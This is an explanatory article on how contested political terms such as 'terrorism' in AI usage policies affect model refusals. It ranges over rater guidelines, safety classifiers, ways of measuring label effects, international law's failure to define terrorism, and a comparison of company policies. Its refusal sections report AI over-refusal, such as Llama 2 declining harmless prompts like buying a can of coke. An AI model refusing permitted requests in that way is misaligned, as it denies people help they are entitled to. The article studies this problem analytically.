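# Contested political terms in AI safety rules: how labels such as "terrorism" affect what models refuse

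## How does a word in a policy come to decide what a model refuses?

Companies that run large language models publish usage policies, which are public rules for what people may do with their products. These policies commonly forbid "terrorism" and "violent extremism". When a request looks like a forbidden use, the model may refuse, which means declining all or part of the request.

"Terrorism" is a contested term, meaning that people dispute on political grounds whether it applies to a given act or group. States have never agreed on a definition. A rule against "promoting terrorism" is a category-based rule, which forbids whatever falls under a named category. Because a model must respond one way or another, someone has to decide what the category covers. Who decides, and at what stage, matters to anyone drafting a policy. It is also relevant to how often a model's response changes when a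 request is reworded but its content stays the same, which experiments can measure.

### From the sentence to the refusal

Suppose a student asks a model to summarize the reasons an armed independence movement gave for its bombing campaign, and the usage policy forbids "content that promotes terrorism". Whether the student gets the summary depends on whether the movement counts as terrorist and whether summarizing its reasons counts as promotion, and both interpretations took shape long before the student asked.

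Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes this process at one company. A team writes the usage policy and stress-tests it with outside specialists, including experts on terrorism and radicalization, by examining how the models respond to difficult prompts. The findings inform changes to the policy, the training and the detection systems. The specialists are therefore the first people after the drafters whose understanding of "terrorism" affects what the model refuses.

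A one-line rule isn't detailed enough for grading answers, so a company that wants consistent labels has to give its raters, the people who judge sample answers, a longer guideline. The guideline might define terrorism by its elements, such as violence against civilians for a political end, or it might point to a designation list, an official list of groups that a state or international body has declared terrorist. The definition by elements would cover the student's movement if it bombed civilians, but a list would miss the movement if it dissolved before anyone kept such lists. If the guideline doesn't define terrorism at all, the label depends on which rater gets the example.

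In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) quote Anthropic's account of an early dataset, for which the company largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful and what was harmful. To measure the latitude this leaves, they had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers under 21 principles, one at a time, and selected the pairs where at least one principle favored one answer and none favored the other. The human raters had chosen against the principles in 28.9% of these pairs in the early dataset and 14.4% in a second one. The raters had not worked from those 21 principles, so these figures don't measure disobedience, but they do give an idea of how much latitude the raters had.

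In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons raters disagree, which are misunderstanding the task, reading an ambiguous policy differently, and holding different values. They found the first two among 123 people who had each rated the same 350 conversations. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, though the task was to judge the model's reply. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing outright, a case the policy did not clearly cover. Better instructions fix the misunderstanding, but they only partly resolve disagreement over a contested term because, as Oesterling and colleagues note, clearing up an ambiguity often means making a normative choice. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly argues that every rating requires interpretation,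 since the rater must decide how broad principles apply to a request and which takes priority when they conflict.

Annotators can agree closely when the answer is on record. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether safeguards respect authorization, three annotators with security experience judged whether each of 200 situations was lawful or forbidden. Given the policy, the request and the evidence, all three agreed on 186. Records usually show whether somebody approved an operation, but they can't settle whether the student's movement was terrorist, and training raters won't change that.

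Developers increasingly use language models to do the rating. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, five models label each item by checking it against a written rule. The rule is explicit, but the models have already picked up a sense of its words from their training text. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez had nine models label five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive speech. Models did better where their own account of the concept resembled the dataset's definition, and improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of initial errors. The models did flag fewer texts when given a narrower definition and more when given a broader one, but their confidence scores stayed about the same, so those scores can't be used to detect that the wrong definition is in use. The study concerned toxicity, and models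 seem unlikely to do better with a word that has a heavier political history, though this is a guess.

Some training methods rely on machine judgment throughout. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises draft answers using written principles, then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and those judgments guide further training. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five models whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The conversations were sampled at random, and many presumably had little to do with the rule being tested, which may inflate the number. On average, all five models leaned toward reading the rules broadly.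 If models read "promoting terrorism" broadly too, a model trained on their judgments may refuse the student's summary.

Training then turns labels into behavior. In the most common method, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers raters preferred. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well, without using the guideline in this step. The language model learns patterns across examples, so if most examples containing "terrorist" were labeled "unsafe", the word can become a trigger word, which raises the chance of refusal whether or not it changes the request.

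Many systems add a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags those that break a policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier never sees the policy at all and infers the rule from thousands of examples that people sorted beforehand. A newer kind reads the policy text at the moment of use, and OpenAI's main reasoning models now also learn the company's safety policies directly. This puts more weight on the text, without making the text any clearer. OpenAI trained its internal classifier by rewarding agreement with human experts, so the experts' reading of the policy still sets the target. The target is hard to hit, too. When a classifier had to match the reference labels under several policies at once, the internal model managed 52.2% and the larger of two public ones 46.3%, according to OpenAI's *Technical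 report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. (A single miss counts as failure there, so accuracy on any one policy is higher.)

Even the order of a policy's clauses can change a model's verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave models a record of an AI agent's actions and a policy to judge it by, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that change when the same model judges the same case twice. A larger, more capable model changed no more verdicts than it did when judging the same case twice.

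When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it entirely. An outside experimenter who sees only the refusal usually cannot tell which part of the system produced it.

### Over-refusal and under-refusal

A model over-refuses when it refuses a request that the rule, properly read, allows, and under-refuses when it answers one that the rule forbids. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test for both errors, with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including a question about where to buy a can of coke. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Those models are long out of date, but the design has lasted because a model that refuses everything would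 get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests.

One rule can produce both errors in the same model, because a category can be too wide in some places and too narrow in others. Suppose a model in effect applies "terrorism" to groups on a designation list and to any request that contains the word. It refuses the student's history question because the word appears in it, but helps a man who is planning to drive a neighboring community out by force, because his group is not on the list. Making the model stricter across the board might stop the man, but it would also turn away more students, so the rule's boundary needs to be moved instead.

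Company tests show that one error can rise as the other falls, or both can fall together. On cybersecurity-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In a similar test, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, refused 84.3% of harmful requests, up from 66.6% for the previous version, and helped with 98.9% of permitted ones, up from 88.7% (Anthropic, 2026). In a test on elections, the same model responded safely to all 300 harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the 300 legitimate ones.

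To calculate any of these percentages, someone first has to sort the requests into harmful and legitimate. This is fairly easy for false information about how to vote, but people disagree about how to sort requests that involve a contested term. A company that grades its model by its own definition learns how well the model follows that definition, which is useful but doesn't test whether the company chose the right one.

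### What stays fixed when the words change

Experiments on wording tend to combine three kinds of change that should be treated separately. The mildest replaces an ordinary word with a synonym, such as "purchase" for "buy" or "describe" for "explain". The second replaces one evaluative label for a group with another. "Militants", "terrorists" and "resistance fighters" may all name the same people while conveying quite different opinions of them. Both are forms of relabeling, which changes the words for a thing but not the requested act. The third, a referent swap, changes only which country, group or person the request concerns.

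Changing the label does not change the facts. Whether the student writes "militants" or "terrorists", the movement planted the same bombs and the summary would contain the same reasons. The label is at most weak evidence about the person asking. Somebody who writes "resistance fighters" may sympathize with them, but people also use the words their newspapers use. The label also does not change what an answer would enable anyone to do.

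A referent swap, which changes the group a request is about, can also change the risk of answering. If a request for a recruitment poster names a group that is recruiting today instead of one that disbanded decades ago, the poster could be used to recruit. Röttger and colleagues relied on this effect when they paired "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, with "kill a person". Both phrases use the same verb, but the target makes the second one dangerous. So if a model refuses a request about one group and answers it about another, the gap may reflect bias or a correct estimate of risk, and refusal rates alone are not enough to determine which.

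Swapping one side for another in a request can show bias only if people already agree that the two sides deserve equal treatment. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political perspectives, for instance on healthcare from a Democratic and then a Republican point of view. Most people accept this about the two parties, but few would accept it in advance about any two armed groups.

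### Measuring the label effect

For relabeling, a simple measure is available. Write each request twice, identical except for the label, and compare how often the model refuses:

label effect = P(refusal | label A) − P(refusal | label B)

Here P(refusal | label A) is the share of the matched requests that the model refuses when they carry label A. Suppose there are 100 matched pairs, and a model refuses 30 of the requests with label A and 12 with label B. The label effect is 30% − 12%, or 18 percentage points.

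That number is compatible with very different behavior, as two possible breakdowns of the same 100 pairs make plain.

| | Refusal under both labels | Refusal under A only | Refusal under B only | Answer under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way pattern | 12 | 18 | 0 | 70 |
| Two-way pattern | 0 | 30 | 12 | 58 |

In the one-way pattern, label A only ever adds refusals, and it does so in 18 pairs. In the two-way pattern, the response depends on the label in 42 pairs, and label B is the one that draws the refusal in 12 of them. Advice to avoid label A would lead to more refusals in those 12. A net effect of zero can also hide changes, because 20 in each direction cancel out. Studies therefore need to report how many pairs changed each way. Weng and colleagues did so when they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one for 200 cases. One model changed 122 verdicts from unsafe to safe and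 1 from safe to unsafe, which is very close to the one-way pattern.

Some changes are noise, since a model may respond differently to the same request on a second try. For that same model, rewording the policy flipped 7% to 9% of verdicts, but rerunning the unchanged policy also gave conflicting verdicts 6.8% of the time. Random changes tend to cancel out in the label effect, but they inflate the counts of changed pairs, so those counts need a baseline from repeated runs.

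The lower refusal rate under label B also doesn't mean that label B led to more harmful answers. In the one-way pattern, if the policy allows all 18 requests that changed, label A caused 18 over-refusals and label B did no harm. If the policy forbids all 18, label B led to 18 under-refusals, but someone still has to read the answers to tell whether they are harmful, since they may be too general to be useful.

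Counting refusals is error-prone. Röttger and colleagues had to add a category for partial refusals after Llama 2, asked about killing time at the airport, first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Automatic counts handle such replies badly. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a detector that searches for stock refusal phrases agreed with human labels on 80% of 200 responses and reported more refusals than people did. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human reviewers found substantive answers in 136 of 500 responses that an automatic judge had marked as refusals. Such errors can distort a comparison between labels as well as a single refusal rate. If a model's answers about "terrorists" open with more disclaimers than its answers about "militants", a phrase detector will report more refusals for "terrorists" even if both sets of answers give the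 same help.

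## Why have states not agreed on a definition of terrorism?

A company that wants an outside standard for "terrorism" might look to international law. States have agreed on treaties against hijacking, hostage-taking, bombing and financing attacks, but a treaty against terrorism as a whole is still a draft after a quarter-century of talks. Most governments find the draft's definition acceptable but disagree about whose violence it should exclude.

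### The draft Comprehensive Convention

After an assassin killed King Alexander of Yugoslavia in Marseille in 1934, members of the League of Nations drafted a convention that defined terrorism as criminal acts "directed against a State" and meant to create a state of terror. Only India ratified it, and it never took effect.

The United Nations took up terrorism in 1972, after the attack on Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics. The agenda item's first title, reproduced in the UN Sixth Committee's *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*, was a compromise. It combined measures to "prevent international terrorism", for governments that wanted a ban, with a study of causes that lie in "misery, frustration, grievance and despair", for governments that sympathized with anti-colonial movements. In 1991 the General Assembly shortened the title to "Measures to eliminate international terrorism".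 Delegates in 2025 were still citing the resolution that shortened it for the principle that terrorism differs from a legitimate struggle against foreign occupation.

India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, and since 2000 the text has been before the Sixth Committee, where all UN members discuss legal questions. The definition under discussion since 2002 says that a person commits the offense by unlawfully and intentionally causing death or serious injury, serious damage to property, or damage that leads to major economic loss. The purpose must be to intimidate a population, or to compel a government or an international organization to act or refrain from acting.

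Delegates have agreed on nearly all the text around that definition. The annex to the UN Sixth Committee's working group report, *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2010), contains the preamble and articles 1, 2 and 4 to 27. It omits article 3, on exclusions, which was article 18 in earlier drafts.

Since then the committee has gone through much the same steps every autumn. In 2025 its working group met twice, and on 21 November the committee adopted without a vote a resolution recommending another group for 2026. Some delegations thought further postponement was unjustified, while others thought it was too early to call a treaty conference while states disagreed on key concepts. The 2026 mandate, as the UN Sixth Committee gives it, repeats the phrase "with a view to finalizing the process" from the previous year.

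Hardly any government opposes a convention in principle. In July 2026 the General Assembly called on states to make every effort to conclude one, in a review of the UN's counter-terrorism strategy that passed by 140 votes to 3. This was the first review to pass without consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*, though not because of the definition. The United States called the text bloated and outdated, Israel said it was too long and old, and Argentina wanted to highlight the need for a proper review. India's ambassador used the occasion to denounce any distinction between good and bad terrorists, as Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India* reported. An Indian delegate repeated the point in the Sixth Committee on 6 October. The New Indian Express' *India pushes early adoption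 of anti-terror convention, seeks accountability for Pahalgam attack* (2026) attributes the delay to countries that want the convention to exclude "freedom fighters". Those countries would describe their position differently, and the drafts show what they asked for.

### Whose violence would the convention leave out?

The coordinator of the negotiations proposed one exclusion clause, which most Western delegations supported. The states of what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc of 57 members, proposed another that differs from it in a few words.

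| Question | Coordinator's text | OIC text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts in an armed conflict fall outside the convention? | Those of "armed forces" | Those of "the parties", "including in situations of foreign occupation" |
| When do other official acts of a state's military fall outside it? | When they are "governed by other rules of international law" | When they are "in conformity with international law" |

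Fighters in an occupied territory might ambush an army patrol to make the occupying government withdraw. The draft's definition covers harm to "any person", including soldiers, so the ambush would be terrorism unless an exclusion applied. Both the OIC text and the coordinator's text exclude the soldiers' return fire, but they treat the fighters differently. The OIC text excludes the ambush because the fighters belong to a party to the conflict. The coordinator's text excludes it only if they count as "armed forces", and lawyers disagree about how far that term extends beyond regular armies.

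If the same fighters bombed a market, they would violate international humanitarian law, which regulates armed conflict and forbids both deliberate attacks on civilians and violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. Because that law governs the bombing, the OIC text would exclude it from the convention too, and a court would have to try the bombers for a war crime instead. India replies that nothing justifies targeting civilians. OIC members can answer that their clause doesn't justify it either. Still, the convention's rules on extradition and prosecution would not apply to the bombers, nor would the label "terrorist", which is what much of the dispute is about.

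An exclusion for foreign occupation also requires somebody to decide which territories are occupied. When Pakistan joined the 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings, it declared that the treaty did not apply to armed struggle for self-determination against foreign occupation, a description it applies to Kashmir. India regards the armed groups there as cross-border terrorists. *India Slams OIC At UN Over Jammu & Kashmir Remarks* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 India rejected the OIC's remarks on the territory and accused the bloc of failing to distinguish victim from perpetrator. The two governments could therefore accept the same exclusion and still disagree about whether it covers attacks in Kashmir.

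The words about a state's military matter most outside armed conflict. Suppose troops fire into a crowd to frighten a province during unrest too limited to count as armed conflict. The coordinator's text excludes the shooting from the convention because human rights law governs it. The OIC text does not exclude it, because the shooting violates human rights law, so other states could prosecute the soldiers as terrorists. Supporters of the coordinator's text can point out that other law already binds armies, and that states accepted almost the same words in the 1997 bombing treaty. Critics see a double standard if throwing a grenade to intimidate a population is terrorism only when the thrower does not belong to a state's military.

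Governments often accuse each other of terror. During the debate in July 2026, Ukraine's delegate described Russia's attacks on its civilians and energy supply as a campaign of terror. Russia's delegate replied that his country strikes only military and related targets and that Kyiv is the one attacking civilians. In 2007 the coordinator tried to satisfy critics with an assurance that excluded acts remain punishable under other laws. But the proposal kept the phrases "armed forces" and "governed by", and the deadlock continued.

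### Treaties that describe acts

States cooperated against particular kinds of attack while they argued about how to define "terrorism" in general. They described each act precisely and obliged every member state to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory.

Under the Hague Convention of 1970, a person on board an aircraft in flight commits an offense by unlawfully seizing it through force, threats or intimidation. The convention doesn't mention terrorism or the hijacker's reasons, so someone fleeing a dictatorship commits the same offense as someone who wants to trade the passengers for prisoners. The 1979 convention on hostages covers anyone who seizes a person and threatens to kill, injure or keep holding them in order to compel a third party. The 1997 bombing convention covers setting off an explosive or other lethal device in a public place, government building, transport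 system or infrastructure facility, with intent to kill, seriously injure, or cause extensive destruction likely to bring major economic loss. Although this treaty has "terrorist" in its title, prosecutors don't have to prove that the bomber meant to terrorize anyone.

Negotiators had to agree on exclusions for these treaties too. The hostage treaty does not apply to hostage-taking in armed conflicts, expressly including wars against colonial domination and alien occupation, but only where the Geneva Conventions require states to prosecute the hostage-taker or hand them over. The bombing treaty has the armed forces exclusion already mentioned. Agreement was probably easier because each treaty dealt with a narrow act, and governments could see what they were giving up.

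However, an attacker may use a method nobody has listed. For example, a man who shoots customers in a café has not hijacked anything, taken a hostage or set off a bomb. States addressed this gap in 1999.

### Article 2(1)(b), element by element

The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism makes it an offense to provide or collect funds for attacks. The funder must intend the money to pay for an attack or know that it will, but the attack need not take place. Article 2(1)(a) covers attacks that are offenses under nine earlier treaties, including the three just described. Article 2(1)(b) adds a general description of attacks that those treaties miss. Almost every state has joined the convention, so this clause is the closest states have come to accepting a general definition in a binding text.

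The clause begins with "any other act", so the method doesn't matter, and the café shooting can qualify. The act must be "intended to cause death or serious bodily injury". The clause therefore does not cover saboteurs who wreck an empty power station without meaning to hurt anyone, though the draft Comprehensive Convention would.

Under this definition, the victim must be a civilian or someone else who is not taking an active part in the hostilities of an armed conflict. That includes a captured soldier but not one on patrol in a war zone. This largely avoids the problem of how to treat an ambush, since the definition doesn't cover attacks on fighting troops and nobody has to argue about excluding them.

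The act's purpose, "by its nature or context", must be to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organization to act or refrain from acting. A robber who kills a shopkeeper for the money in the till has no such purpose. The words "nature or context" allow a court to infer the purpose from the circumstances, without a confession or manifesto.

The campaign of the independence movement in the student's question from the previous section would meet every element of the offense if the movement planted bombs to kill civilians until the government granted independence. The merits of independence are not an element, and Article 6 requires states to ensure that political, ideological or religious considerations never justify the offense. If the movement attacked only soldiers who were fighting in a war, its campaign would not meet the definition.

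Proving the elements can be hard. When Ukraine sued Russia under this convention over support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine, the International Court of Justice declined in 2017 to order interim measures on that part of the case because it found too little evidence at that stage of the required intention or knowledge, and of the purpose to intimidate or compel. In 2019 the court held that "any person" in the convention includes state officials, but that the convention does not cover financing by a state as such.

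Jordan, Egypt and Syria accepted the clause only with a declaration that they did not regard resistance to foreign occupation as terrorism within its meaning. Several Western governments objected. A fighter who deliberately kills civilians while resisting occupation meets the definition as written, but these three parties to the treaty have reserved the right not to treat the killing as terrorism.

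The clause has also been used outside financing cases. Canada's immigration law allowed the government to deport people involved in "terrorism" without defining the word, and in *Suresh v. Canada* (2002) the Supreme Court had to decide whether that was too vague to enforce. The judges used the description in Article 2(1)(b), which they thought caught the essence of what the world understands by the term. Their position was much like that of a rater whose guideline forbids "terrorism" without defining it, but the judges published their interpretation and lower courts had to follow it.

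### Security Council resolutions 1566 and 1373

In October 2004, a month after gunmen seized a school in Beslan, Russia, and more than 330 people died, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1566. Its third paragraph is the closest the Council has come to defining terrorism. It covers hostage-taking and criminal acts intended to kill or seriously injure, if their purpose is to provoke "a state of terror", intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organization to act or refrain from acting. Under the paragraph, no political, ideological or religious consideration can justify such acts.

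The definition in resolution 1566 is wider than Article 2(1)(b) in some respects. It adds hostage-taking and the purpose of provoking terror, and it protects people generally, "including" civilians. But the acts must also "constitute offences within the scope of" the existing terrorism treaties, which have their own exclusions. A government that wants armed forces left out can therefore accept the resolution and rely on the exclusion in the bombing treaty, which may help explain the unanimous vote. Since 2024, India has proposed using the resolution's definition as a basis for the talks on the convention. Delegates would then have a familiar text, but they would still have to write article 3.

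Resolution 1373 has had far more effect, though it doesn't define terrorism. The Council adopted it on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, under the chapter of the UN Charter that allows it to bind all members. States had to criminalize the financing of terrorist acts, freeze the assets of those involved, deny them safe haven, make terrorist acts serious crimes in domestic law, and report within 90 days to a new Counter-Terrorism Committee. The order to criminalize financing follows the 1999 convention almost word for word, but the Council replaced the convention's description of the attacks with the phrase "terrorist acts".

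The Security Council therefore had a definition available and left it out of the resolution. This made quick agreement possible and let every government begin work at once with whatever definition it preferred. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who became the first chair of the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, told the General Assembly that "what looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism". That is good enough for a mass murder of office workers and airline passengers, but it gives little help in deciding whether an ambush or an attack on a power station is terrorism.

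As a result, all states had a duty to act against terrorism, but each decided for itself what the term covered. Some governments enacted narrow definitions, while others wrote laws broad enough to reach strikes, protests or critics of the state, and could say that the Council required them to act. The duty also led states to make greater use of designation lists, each drawn up by its own criteria. A quarter of a century later, delegates were still raising these concerns. In the July 2026 debate, the European Union's delegate warned against using counter-terrorism measures to suppress dissent, and Mexico's delegate spoke of "legal vagueness and fragmentation". *What's Next After UN Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform* (Kimari, Alexion and Homstad, 2026) criticized the strategy review for leaving human rights protections weak.

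The Council has also had difficulty agreeing on references to specific groups. It prepared a statement for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, its first on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over such references, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### Has customary law settled the question?

One international court has held that states already have a definition. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon tried the people accused of the 2005 Beirut truck bombing that killed former prime minister Rafik Hariri and 21 others. Its judges had to apply Lebanese criminal law, which defined terrorism partly by the means used, such as explosives or poisons that create a public danger. In February 2011 the appeals judges, led by Antonio Cassese, interpreted that law in light of international law. They found that a crime of terrorism had emerged in customary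 law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a general practice because they believe the law requires it.

The crime the judges described has three elements. Someone commits or threatens a criminal act, such as murder, kidnapping or arson. They intend to spread fear among the population or to coerce a national or international authority. The act is also transnational, for example because the attackers come from abroad. The judges limited their finding to peacetime and thought a rule for armed conflict might be emerging.

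| | Article 2(1)(b), 1999 | Resolution 1566, 2004 | Special Tribunal, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Any act meant to kill or seriously injure | A criminal act meant to kill or seriously injure, or hostage-taking | Any serious criminal act, or the threat of one |
| Victims | Civilians and others not taking part in fighting | People generally, "including" civilians | No limit stated |
| Purpose | Intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organization | The same, or provoke a state of terror | Spread fear, or coerce an authority |
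| Further condition | None | Must be an offense under a terrorism treaty | Transnational; peacetime |
| Political motive | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The similarity between these columns is the best argument for the tribunal's view. National laws, regional treaties and UN resolutions repeatedly described terrorism as a violent crime committed with the aim of intimidating or coercing, and the judges reasoned that states could agree on this rule while disagreeing about its exceptions. Similarly, states agree that murder is a crime although their laws on self-defense differ.

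Ben Saul, an international lawyer who later became the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, rejected the decision in *Legislating from a Radical Hague* (2011). He argued that the judges had misread or exaggerated every type of evidence they used. National laws differ widely, he wrote, and a state that punishes terrorism at home does not necessarily believe that international law contains such a crime. He also argued that states had chosen treaties on particular offenses because they could not agree on a general one. Saul worried that a court that finds a new crime in customary law may punish defendants for something that was not clearly a crime when they did it. Kai Ambos, a criminal lawyer, took a milder position in *Judicial Creativity at the Special Tribunal for Lebanon* (2011). He agreed with the tribunal that the general elements of a definition can be drawn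 from the sources, but thought that terrorism had only come close to being an international crime in its own right. He thought the tribunal could simply have applied Lebanese law.

The critics seem to have the stronger legal argument. If customary international law already defined the crime, it would be odd for states to keep negotiating a definition every autumn, and the UK Supreme Court found in *R v Gul* (2013) that international law had no accepted norm on what constitutes terrorism. The tribunal also limited its definition to peacetime, which leaves out ambushes and occupied territory, where states disagree most. Its decision is better evidence that states share the core of a definition than that they have agreed on a complete one.

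### Does the label change how people judge an act?

Governments would have less reason to argue over the word "terrorism" if it did not affect how the public sees an event. Researchers have tested whether it does by describing the same event to people using different labels.

In *What Does the "Terrorist" Label Really Do?*, Baele, Sterck and colleagues (2017) had 481 participants read one of three press articles about a street shooting. The articles described the shooting identically but called the attacker a "terrorist", a "shooter" or an "Islamist". "Terrorist" and "Islamist" both had very strong effects on how threatening participants found the situation and on which security policies they favored. In an experiment in *The terror of 'terrorists'*, calling a group terrorist made participants judge it less rational. It also made them less willing to understand the group's grievances or negotiate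 with it, and more willing to accept violence against it.

The most detailed figures come from Israel, and most of the acts they cover are nonviolent. Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter (2023), in *Is terrorism necessarily violent?*, surveyed 2,005 Israeli Jews in May 2022. Each participant read one sentence in which Israeli leaders condemned one of four Palestinian actions: an attempt to kill and injure citizens, a campaign for an economic boycott, a petition to the international court in The Hague, or illegal building in the West Bank. Each action had two versions, one of which also called it terrorism, for instance "economic terrorism". The researchers randomly assigned about 250 people to each of the eight versions. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that the action was terrorism, that it was legitimate, and that Israel would be justified in using force to stop it.

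Across the three nonviolent actions, the label raised average agreement that the action was terrorism from 6.4 to 6.8. Support for force rose by a similar or smaller amount, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.088), and views of legitimacy barely changed. The study doesn't report a separate label effect for the violent action, so its results don't show whether the word changes how people judge a killing. The researchers suspected that the label would matter less for violence, since people link violence with terrorism anyway.

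The label seemed to have a larger effect on voters for centrist parties. Their agreement that the action was terrorism rose from 6.1 to 6.9, their support for force rose from 6.3 to 7.2, and the estimated share who strongly supported force rose from 38.4% to 53.2%. These are large shifts for one added word, but they rest on roughly 265 people, and the full results that Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter published show that the comparison with left-wing voters is uncertain. The label's effect on support for force was 0.95 points larger among centrists than among left-wingers, with a standard error of 0.51. Its effect on calling the action terrorism was 0.57 points larger, with a standard error of 0.52, so that difference could easily be chance. The researchers had also predicted a stronger effect on the left or the right, not in the center.

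A repeat with 1,135 American volunteers, who read about Iranian actions, somewhat supported the pattern. The label raised agreement that the action was terrorism by about 0.9 points among liberals, 0.6 among conservatives and 1.6 among people who leaned neither way. That last group had only about 120 people, and this analysis included the violent action.

Participants rated violent Palestinian actions an average of 1.8 points higher than nonviolent ones on the terrorism question, a difference more than four times the effect of the leaders' label. The gap was about 4.6 points among left-wing voters, 2.6 among centrists and 1.0 among right-wing voters. Many right-wing participants thus treated a court petition as nearly the same kind of act as a killing. The survey covered only one side of a bitter conflict, but its results give any company a reason to be wary of letting raters apply the word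 "terrorism" by intuition.

Evidence on the effect of labels is mixed. Ben Sasson-Gordis and Yakter cite work by Feick, Donnay and McCabe (2021) in which the label had a negligible effect on perceived threat compared with emotionally heightened descriptions of the violence. The word seems able to affect people's judgments, but the evidence doesn't support a general estimate of how much.

Other experiments keep the act fixed and change the attacker, which is a referent swap. For *Muslim identity and 'terrorism'*, researchers took a real article about a crime by a Muslim and wrote a version with a non-Muslim attacker. In two experiments with 60 people each, participants called the crime terrorism more often when the attacker was Muslim. The Monkey Cage's *Should Robert Bowers, the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting suspect, be called a terrorist?* (2018) describes a larger study whose second wave,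 with 450 participants, took place shortly after a Muslim gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The link between the attacker's religion or ethnicity and the label was no stronger than before, so it doesn't seem to depend on recent news.

### Agreement on acts, disagreement on exemptions and motives

States have not agreed on whether fighters against an occupation, or soldiers acting under orders, can commit terrorism. Almost all states accept that hijacking an airliner, taking hostages, bombing a bus station and paying for the murder of civilians are crimes, and these acts cover a large part of what most people mean by terrorism. Even governments with opposite views of Kashmir or Palestine have agreed to treat many of them as crimes.

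States also disagree about whether motive should matter. The treaties refer to what the violence was meant to achieve, such as frightening a population or coercing a government, but not to why the attacker wanted it. The General Assembly's 1994 declaration on terrorism, however, condemns acts intended to provoke terror "for political purposes". British and Canadian law require a political, religious or ideological cause, and British law also accepts a racial one. The public seems to care about motive too. Huff and Kertzer (2017), in *People are more likely to describe a violent event as terrorism*, found that people use the word more readily when the attacker has policy goals. Motive also matters in the dispute over occupation, because whether fighting counts as a struggle for self-determination depends largely on what the fighters want.

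In the late 1980s Colombia's Medellín cartel bombed civilians to force the government to stop extraditing traffickers to the United States. This is clearly terrorism under Article 2(1)(b) of the 1999 Terrorist Financing Convention, which covers killing civilians to compel a government. The British and Canadian definitions also require a political, religious or similar cause, so a prosecutor in either country would first have to persuade a court that avoiding extradition is a political cause.

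## What do AI companies' rules say, and whose definition do they use?

The Medellín cartel's bombings would also be a hard case for an AI company. The large developers all forbid terrorism. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI (the renamed xAI) publish no definition that would settle whether killing civilians to stop extraditions counts, so their raters, reviewers and models have to decide.

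### The rules in force in December 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a third-party archive of company terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August, and the *Terms of Use* (2026) of DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, date from March. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of models that anyone can download, and Meta's September 2026 rules for developers who build on its AI glasses repeat that policy's line on terrorism.

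| Developer | What it forbids under the name of terrorism | Where it forbids violence in general |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Inciting, facilitating or promoting "violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior", and material support for those "associated with" them | In a separate clause on "any act of violence or intimidation" |
| OpenAI | Use for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" | In the same line |
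| Google | Content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism" | In a separate clause on violence and incitement |
| Meta | Illegal activity such as "violence or terrorism" | In the same line |
| SpaceXSI | Critically harming human life, or promoting such harm, "including pro-terrorist activities" | In the same line, with a separate ban on destroying property |
| DeepSeek | Content that "facilitates, promotes, incites or glorifies violence or terrorist/extremism content" | In the same line |

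Anthropic's policy defines some of its terms. A minor, for example, is anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction", so a user can't point to a lower age in local law. The policy doesn't define "terrorism" or "violent extremism", and neither does DeepSeek's list of forbidden content. Meta treats terrorism as an example of illegal activity, which suggests that the law defines it, but people run Llama 4 in many countries and the clause doesn't specify which country's law applies.

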